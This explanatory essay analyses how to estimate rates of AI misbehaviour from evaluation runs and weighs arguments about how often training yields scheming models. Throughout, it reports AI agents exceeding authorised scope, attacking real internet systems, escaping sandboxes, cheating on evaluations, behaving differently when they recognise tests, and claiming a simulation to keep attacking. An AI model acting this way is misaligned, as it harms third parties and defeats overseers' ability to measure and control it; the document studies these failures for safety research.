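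AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, the instructions identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems they weren't allowed to attack. But nobody had explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the open internet.

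Ten in 122 is 8.2%. A different 122 runs would probably have given a somewhat different figure, and a 95% confidence interval allows for this. It comes from a method whose range contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For k failures in n runs, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, Wilson's method gives

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

which here is 4.5% to 14.4%.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of failure. AISI's runs met neither condition. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions given to the agent led it to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope.

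AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 across nine runs and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five others combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The 8.2% therefore depends on how many runs each model had, and is not the rate of any particular model. If AISI had run Mythos 5 half as many times, the expected overall rate would have been about 5.5%, even with the same models. The clean results also don't rule out that another model is as bad as Mythos 5. If the five other models had about nine runs each, a model with Mythos 5's incident rate would have had a 12% chance of completing its nine without an incident.

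Longer clean records are more informative. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n independent runs without failure, equal to 0.05 gives the highest run rate p that a clean record leaves plausible at the 95% level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 test runs with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A policy that failed at that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses, so heavy use can expose failures that a thousand tests missed. The limit applies only to uses that resemble the tests.

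### One model, many rates

In September 2026, AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), a test based on the summer's incidents. A supply-chain attack reaches its targets through software that they rely on. AISI gave OpenAI's models difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation and counted how often they carried out such an attack on software outside the challenge. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The classifiers were again turned off. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval.

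OpenAI had meanwhile built its own test of whether models exceed their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. This reverses the result of AISI's test, in which Astra did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI had also measured cheating in its ordinary cyber evaluations, counting any attempt to reach the goal through an action that was out of scope or explicitly prohibited. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and reports that every model AISI tested cheated at least sometimes. That makes four rates for GPT-5.6 Sol:

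| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 122-run exercise | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 2.9% | not included |
| AISI, September simulation | Completed attack outside the challenge | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| AISI, ordinary cyber evaluations | Attempted cheating | 12.6% | not reported |
| OpenAI, difficult or impossible tasks | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

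These rates don't contradict one another, because each is an average over different situations and uses a different definition of failure. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate one of the summer's incidents, finds the fall to about zero in OpenAI's tests discouraging. In a comment quoted by Transformer, he says it looks like "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI fixing specific misbehaviours but leaving the drives behind them in place. We would expect the AISI result if he is right, but it could also have arisen because Astra recognised the simulation.

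How often a model carries out an attack can depend on whether another model started it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) summarised Mythos 5's most serious run from AISI's July exercise, up to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code, and had several models continue from that summary in a simulation. GPT-5.5, which never completed an attack in the September test, often continued this one. Six of the seven models frequently continued the attack under conditions in which, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person reviewing the code was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

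The measured rate of harmful actions depends as much on which runs are counted as on which test is used. Anthropic found four incidents, spanning seven runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations that were supposed to have no internet connection. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, which gives a rate of about 1 in 69 million. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and had found six of the seven runs, or about 1 in 23,500. When Anthropic simulated a misconfigured exercise that could be solved only by going out of scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave a model no comparable opportunity, and they came from many models, so the rate of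 1 in 69 million is weak evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves when it has one.

A single run can also make a model look safer than it is. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped the attack. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most reruns.

### Models that notice the test

Suppose a model recognises a share a of test runs as tests, misbehaves at rate f₁ in those, and at rate f₀ in the rest. Then

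measured rate = a f₁ + (1 − a) f₀

Test results can be too favourable or too harsh when a model recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. If it instead misbehaves in 30% of the tests it recognises, because it thinks nobody can be hurt, and in 2% of other runs, the measured rate is about 27%.

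Both effects may be present in current models. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from Claude Opus 5.5, but its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, which they think may explain part of the improvement over earlier Claude models. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of their work because it recognised the simulations too often. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their environment was a simulation.

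Mythos 5 attacked real systems on the internet while saying it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the surrounding task, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic therefore now thinks the model was interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, partly because some models also say this in ordinary use.

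### Why the sample of policies is small

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

If the 1,200 agents had acted independently, the rate of joining would be 58%, give or take 3 percentage points. But an agent that reads another's plans may join because of them. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, n agents carry about as much information as

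n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 1,200 and ρ = 0.1, that is about ten agents, and the interval widens to between 30% and 82%. For the policy rate, the number is smaller still. Running one model 1,200 times gives 1,200 runs of one policy, so the 700 agents were not 700 independent examples of what training produces.

Running each model more times doesn't solve this problem. Suppose AISI had run each of its seven models a million times and found five acceptable. Even if the seven were a random sample of what training produces, the interval for the share of acceptable policies would be 36% to 92%. If all seven had been acceptable, up to 35% of trained policies could still be unacceptable. Reducing that limit to 1% would take about 300 independent policies, all acceptable.

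Current models are far from independent of one another. A few companies make nearly all the leading ones, often by improving an earlier model, and models from the same company also seem to behave alike. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a comparison by the AI safety company Gray Swan. It measured how often models exploit loopholes to get a good score. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 was at 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at 62.8%. These large differences suggest that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal. They don't establish what share of policies is acceptable, because that figure would depend on which models the tracker included and what rate counted as acceptable.

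Companies also choose which models to release. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models. A survey of released models would leave out GPT-6.1 Astra.

Suppose half of the models a company trains are acceptable, and 95% of the acceptable models and 20% of the others pass its tests. If the company releases only the models that pass, about 83% of its released models will be acceptable. If the unacceptable models can recognise tests and 90% of them pass, that share falls to about 51%. Testing can therefore make released models much better than the average trained model, but only to the extent that the tests work. Published incidents are biased in the opposite direction, because people investigate and report the runs that went wrong.

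Developers' own risk ratings combine test results with judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, says the company had rated the alignment risk of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as very low and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes Anthropic's risk rating for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". On 30 July, six days after the card, Anthropic disclosed the first three of its incidents. It later wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

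The rating could still be right, because it concerns the risk from a model in use, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody is instructing Claude to conduct a cyberattack. But that risk can be very low even with a 30% rate of harmful action in a test designed to provoke it, so readers can't convert the rating into a run rate or a policy rate.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* comes closer to using a base rate of policies. Its grounds for its prior expectations about sabotage include experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates. Earlier models are a sensible comparison, but each new model comes from a changed training process. Mythos 5 did worse than both older and newer Claude models on several of Anthropic's tests, so a developer can't assume that the next model will resemble the last few.

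### What this implies for each standard

Under the strictest standard, an exact match with ideal human values, only failures are informative. A model that attacks bystanders to finish an exercise doesn't match those values, but one that leaves them alone might still want a future that people would hate.

The evidence bears most directly on the obedience standard, under which an AI reliably follows instructions and accepts correction. In applying that standard, it matters whether anyone had stated the rule that a model broke. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes a test called Siren, in which Claude models did routine work inside deliberately weak sandboxes (closed-off computer environments) with something useful to the task outside. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent models got out, tried to get out or looked outside 21% to 32%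 of the time, though they rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

Much of the measured misbehaviour may therefore come from unclear instructions, which developers and users can improve. But clear instructions didn't always work. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets after AISI stated that only the listed local systems were in scope. Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with an interval of 4% to 30%). These models fail a standard that requires them to obey every clear prohibition, though they could pass one that tolerates occasional violations if somebody catches them.

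None of the published runs caused a catastrophe, so every model is so far consistent with the loosest standard. The chance of a catastrophe is roughly the rate of dangerous attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, and attempts are becoming more likely to succeed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. Even so, the same rate of unsanctioned attacks would be more dangerous in the newer models.

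A clean record is also weak evidence against scheming, but the agents in these incidents don't look much like schemers. They attacked while evaluators were recording them, and Anthropic found no sign in its own cases that Claude had any goal beyond the assigned task. The agents seem to have pursued the task without enough regard for anyone else. Evaluators can provoke and measure that fault, as AISI and Anthropic have done, but they can learn little from its frequency about how common schemers are.

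## How estimates combine counts with the effects of training

A failure rate from a test describes a model that already exists. To estimate the chance that a future training run will produce an acceptable policy, people often start with how common acceptable policies are and then adjust for how strongly training favours them.

### Prior odds and selection

The calculation has the same form as Scherlis and Belrose's formula for volumes, but it can start from any count. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The odds of getting an acceptable policy after training are the prior odds, which come from the count, multiplied by how many times more strongly training favours acceptable policies than all the others. If both quantities are expressed in bits, as base-2 logarithms,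 they are added instead of multiplied.

Suppose a count gives prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000, or about 20 bits against an acceptable policy.

| How strongly training favours acceptable policies | Final odds | Chance of an acceptable policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10 bits | 1 to 977 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 15 bits | 1 to 31 | 3% |
| 20 bits | about even | 51% |
| 25 bits | 34 to 1 | 97% |
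| 30 bits | 1,074 to 1 | 99.9% |

The chance rises from 3% to 97% between 15 and 25 bits and hardly changes outside that range. So someone who knows the effect of training only to within 20 bits knows very little about the result.

This kind of ignorance can produce a moderate probability. If every value from 0 to 25 bits seems equally likely, the average chance of an acceptable policy is about 20%, even though most values in that range give a chance near zero and most of the rest give a high one. If the range is 0 to 100 bits, the average is about 80%. The count is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from beliefs about training.

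### Evidence that both kinds of policy fit

In *Summing up*, the section of his report on scheming that weighs the arguments together, Carlsmith says counting arguments tend to go wrong by neglecting how much selection can overcome a count. He borrows an example from Mark Xu. A stranger who meets Carlsmith should at first think it very unlikely that his name is Joseph Carlsmith, because very few people have that name. Once Carlsmith gives his name, the stranger should believe him.

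Suppose that one person in a million has the name, and that only one in 100 million of the others would claim to have it. His statement then raises the odds that he has the name from 1:1,000,000 to 100:1. This is strong evidence against his being an ordinary stranger, but it doesn't count against his being an impostor, because an impostor posing as Carlsmith would give the same name.

Good behaviour in training has the same limitation. Suppose acceptable policies pass every test, while unacceptable ones pass each test with an independent chance of 99%. About 1,400 passes in a row then give 20 bits of evidence for an acceptable policy, enough to raise prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 to about even. If unacceptable policies also pass every test, the odds stay at 1 to 1,000,000 even after a billion passes.

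The evidence may therefore be more useful if it comes before a model understands that it is in training. Carlsmith points out that until then, the model has no reason to hide a long-term goal, so training penalises the goal if it leads the model to give up reward. Developers can also use adversarial training, where they look for situations that provoke the unwanted behaviour and train against it. A schemer that understands its situation would behave well in those situations too, so adversarial training would no longer distinguish it from an acceptable model.

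On the companion website to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that many goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and that most of these would turn out badly if the AI pursued them hard. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that one could say the same of anyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or planning to poison everyone. Even if most possible goals that involve sharing cookies aren't generous, nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

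They are right about the colleague, but the cookies fit both explanations. The reason to dismiss the plot is that colleagues often share food and almost never poison it. This base rate comes from a real population, so it is far better than a count of imaginable goals. There is no such record for AIs more capable than people.

Barnett and colleagues suggest comparing training to human learning instead of evolution. Evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour, which they think makes it more like learning in a brain. Someone raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too. This is a reason to put the prior odds of an aligned policy much higher than counting goals would suggest. How much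 higher is unclear, since the person in the example starts with a human brain and an AI doesn't.

### The aimed shot

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill objected to the argument that aligned goals are a small part of the space of goals. He wrote that most directions in which someone can fire a gun miss the target, but that this is little evidence about whether an aimed shot will hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he co-wrote, gives two more examples. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, and very few genomes produce working wings, yet engineers built aircraft and animals evolved flight more than once.

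That essay is about how good the future will be, not about AI policies, but it shows how the objection can change an estimate. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After considering whether people might aim at a very good future and compromise with one another to get it, he raised this to between 5% and 10%, though he still thought the target was narrow.

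*Against Muddling Through*, a series of posts by a defender of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to reviews of the book. It answers MacAskill by moving the target farther away. If the target is somewhere beyond the Moon and MacAskill is aiming a musket at it, one can confidently predict that he will miss. The author accepts that the complexity of a goal doesn't show which goals will emerge from training, but argues that it does show which ones won't emerge unless somebody has sophisticated enough tools.

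The author sees two ways to align an AI with human values. Developers could specify the values formally, which philosophers have been trying to do for millennia with modest progress, or they could give the AI a motive to work out what people value and act on it. The second approach requires a training target that reliably produces this motive, and the author thinks AI companies have none. Copying human behaviour wouldn't be enough, because behaviour comes from inconsistent drives that the AI would need to untangle. Competence is easier to produce, since rewarding an AI for solving problems tends to make it better at solving them. The author expects that a developer who split its resources equally between alignment and competence would make much faster progress on competence.

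A calculation shows how MacAskill and the series could both be right. A round target with a radius of half a metre, 50 metres away, takes up 1 in 40,000 of all the directions in which someone could fire. If the shots scatter around its centre with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres in each direction, about 96% hit. If the target is 5 kilometres away and the angular scatter is the same, about 1 shot in 3,200 hits, ignoring wind and gravity. Random firing would hit once in 400 million shots, so aiming makes a hit about 125,000 times as likely, a gain of 17 bits, but almost every shot still misses.

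So the share of directions that hit the target doesn't settle either case. MacAskill disagrees with the series about how the accuracy of current training methods compares with what alignment requires. The series also predicts that the target is tiny, whether it is full human values or something like obedience. Someone who thinks that many imperfect policies would be obedient enough is in effect assuming a larger and closer target.

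Errors of aim can also be systematic. If the gun's sights point two metres to one side of the target at 50 metres, the shooter will almost never hit it, and a steadier hand makes a hit even less likely. This is closer to what Yudkowsky expects. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes him as predicting that training will get some values roughly right in familiar situations, but that what the AI would most want in other situations will be very different from what its developers hoped.

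Barnett and colleagues expect AI developers to release successive versions and fix what goes wrong, as makers of cars and planes did. They argue that there will be many AIs between those too weak to resist people and those able to defeat everyone. MacAskill similarly wants people to use AIs they have already aligned to help align a slightly stronger one, then repeat the process. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods tested on AIs too weak to take over have to work the first time they are used on an AI that could take over. *Against Muddling Through* argues that any AI smart enough to solve alignment will also be smart enough to rebel.

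How much repetition helps depends on whether people notice the failures. Suppose a chain of ten generations of AI breaks whenever one generation is misaligned. If each generation has a 98% chance of being aligned, the chain has an 82% chance of staying intact. At 90% each, that chance falls to 35%. But the chain can survive a misaligned generation if people detect and repair it.

### The behavioural selection model

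In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published a more detailed account of what training favours, which they call the behavioural selection model. In this model, a cognitive pattern is anything inside an AI that influences what it does, such as a motivation. A pattern is fit if the actions it causes in training lead to it influencing the AI's behaviour in deployment, when people use the finished AI. Mallen and Shlegeris predict an AI's motivations by combining the fitness of each with an implicit prior, which covers everything else that makes training more likely to produce one pattern than another.

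Three kinds of motivation can be as fit as possible:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake.
- A schemer wants influence in deployment as a means to some long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
- A kludge wants a collection of things that happened to go with reward in training, such as passing the tests for a program or pleasing the user.

The motivations that developers intend may be less fit than all three kinds above if the rewards contain mistakes. Suppose a model has to write programs, and an automatic test sometimes gives full marks to code that only contains the expected answers. A model that wants to write working code will lose some reward whenever the honest solution fails the test or is too hard to find, while models with any of the other three kinds of motivation would cheat whenever cheating would earn more reward.

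Even a small disadvantage can compound. If training worked like repeated rounds of selection, and intended motivations did 1% worse than the alternatives in each round, they would fall behind by 20 bits after about 1,400 rounds. SGD changes one network in small steps and doesn't keep a population of competing policies, so this calculation only illustrates how a difference could compound.

The same arithmetic could work against schemers. If the extra reasoning that scheming requires put them at a 0.1% disadvantage in each round, they would fall behind by 100 bits after about 69,000 rounds. Carlsmith is more optimistic about training that has little slack, where a model has to perform almost perfectly and has no room for unnecessary reasoning. He is more worried if SGD can settle on a schemer early in training and stay there, even though another model would perform better.

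If there is only one best way to behave in training, fitness-seekers, schemers and optimal kludges all behave that way, so they are equally fit and their relative probabilities depend on the prior. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, and Carlsmith's counting argument relies on this. But the number of possible goals is only one part of the prior. Other parts include how simple a motivation is and what the model had already learned from human writing. Many different collections of proxies could also make up a kludge, so it isn't obvious that counting favours schemers over kludges.

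Mallen has discussed how developers' own testing adds a further round of selection. Developers try out a model and, if they dislike what they see, change the training or choose a different model. This favours motivations that look good to developers. The table gives an invented example, which leaves out fitness-seekers for simplicity. Intended motivations, kludges and schemers start with equal weight. Flawed rewards then cut the weight of intended motivations by a factor of 32, and testing removes 31 of every 32 kludges but no schemers.

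| Stage | Intended motivations | Kludges | Schemers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After training on flawed rewards | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| After developers' tests | 3% | 3% | 94% |
| After tests, if schemers started out 1,000 times rarer | 49% | 49% | 2% |

In this example, testing removes nearly all the kludges but makes intended motivations only slightly more likely, unless schemers were rare to begin with. The prior matters most for policies that tests can't detect. Testing may help more by leading developers to correct the rewards that put intended motivations at a disadvantage.

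The three kinds can behave very differently after training. A kludge that cheats on coding tests may be unlikely to pursue a competent plan in an unfamiliar situation, while a more capable reward-seeker would have reason to look for new ways to get reward, including by manipulating people. How often a model cheats therefore doesn't show how dangerous its successors would be.

A later clarification of the model says that the model leaves out an AI's reflection on what it wants, which might turn out to be the main cause of its motivations. AIs that can remember, communicate with one another and keep learning might also develop new motivations in deployment, much as human culture has produced motives that natural selection alone doesn't explain. An estimate based only on selection in training wouldn't cover those changes.

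### Where the stated numbers come from

Carlsmith gives a probability of about 25% for scheming, which means that a model does well in training in substantial part so that it, or other AIs, can gain power later. The estimate applies to a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. Its developers first train it to predict data and then train it with human feedback on a varied set of long, real-world tasks, taking no special precautions against scheming.

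Carlsmith says his 25% figure is a gut estimate with no quantitative model behind it. Goals that would lead to scheming seem very common to him, which worries him. But when he imagines a particular model, scheming seems to require several specific things to be true at once: the model has ambitious long-term goals, doing well in training would really help it achieve them, and it reasons coherently enough to see this. Giving each of these three conditions a 63% chance and multiplying would produce 25%, though Carlsmith didn't calculate it that way.

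He also could not have derived his 25% from his made-up ratio of 2^100 schemer-like goals to every other goal. That would require about 101.6 bits of selection against schemers. With 90 bits, scheming would be 99.9% likely, and with 110 bits, about 0.1% likely. Nobody can estimate selection that precisely, so the count contributes to his figure only as a general reason for concern.

Carlsmith thinks that shorter tasks or early adversarial training might be fairly simple ways to reduce the risk of scheming, and that more powerful models would increase it. He puts a lower probability on a model that schemes and also actively undermines its developers during training, for example by deliberately doing badly at some tasks, because this would reduce its reward. The other 75% includes models that seek reward or have other unintended goals, so it isn't the chance of an acceptable policy.

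The critic in the 2026 exchange about measures started from something much more like a count, a 1 in 10^9,999 chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly. The critic's estimate rose to roughly 20% for a network built from a language model, and to perhaps 50% after all the training. The 20% was the average of a range of odds from about 1 to 10^998 at worst to 10 to 1 at best. An average that high requires at least a fifth of the weight to be near the favourable end, so it reflects a belief about training rather than the count.

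The critic contrasted this with people who start at 50%, move to 95% because of training on human feedback, and reach 99% after adding monitoring and other precautions. Those two steps amount to about 4 bits and 2 bits. These people and the critic start about 33,000 bits apart but end up within 7 bits. The critic offered all these numbers only as an illustration, so they aren't evidence about either starting point.

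MacAskill's figures are for AI takeover rather than misalignment. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he gives 1% to 40% as an example of a takeover risk that is high but not extremely high, and mentions having said 1% to 10% on a podcast. A takeover requires an AI that would attempt one and succeed, so a low estimate of takeover risk is compatible with a high estimate of misalignment. For example, if 40% of trained policies were unacceptable and one in eight of those led to a takeover, the risk of takeover would be 5%.

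| Who gave the figure | What it describes | Figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Scheming, under his conditions | about 25% | Judgement, with a count as one reason for concern |
| Belrose and Pope | Scheming that emerges spontaneously | perhaps 0.1% or less | Judgement about what SGD favours |
| The critic in 2026 | A random superintelligent network is friendly | 1 in 10^9,999 | An imagined count, with invented numbers |
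| The critic in 2026 | A network is friendly after all its training | perhaps 50% | Judgement about training |
| MacAskill | AI takeover | 1% to 10%, or more broadly 1% to 40% | Judgement |

None of these people counted policies or parameter settings. Carlsmith's figure differs from Belrose and Pope's by about 8 bits, ignoring the difference in their conditions. That difference matters a lot for whether to worry, but it is tiny compared with the hundreds or thousands of bits in a typical count.

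Surveys often ask about concern instead of the probability that training produces an acceptable policy. In a study published in 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts. 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Most of the concerned experts therefore can't have been relying on a count that uses that idea, at least under its usual name. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts, perhaps because the arguments persuade people or because people who are already worried seek them out.
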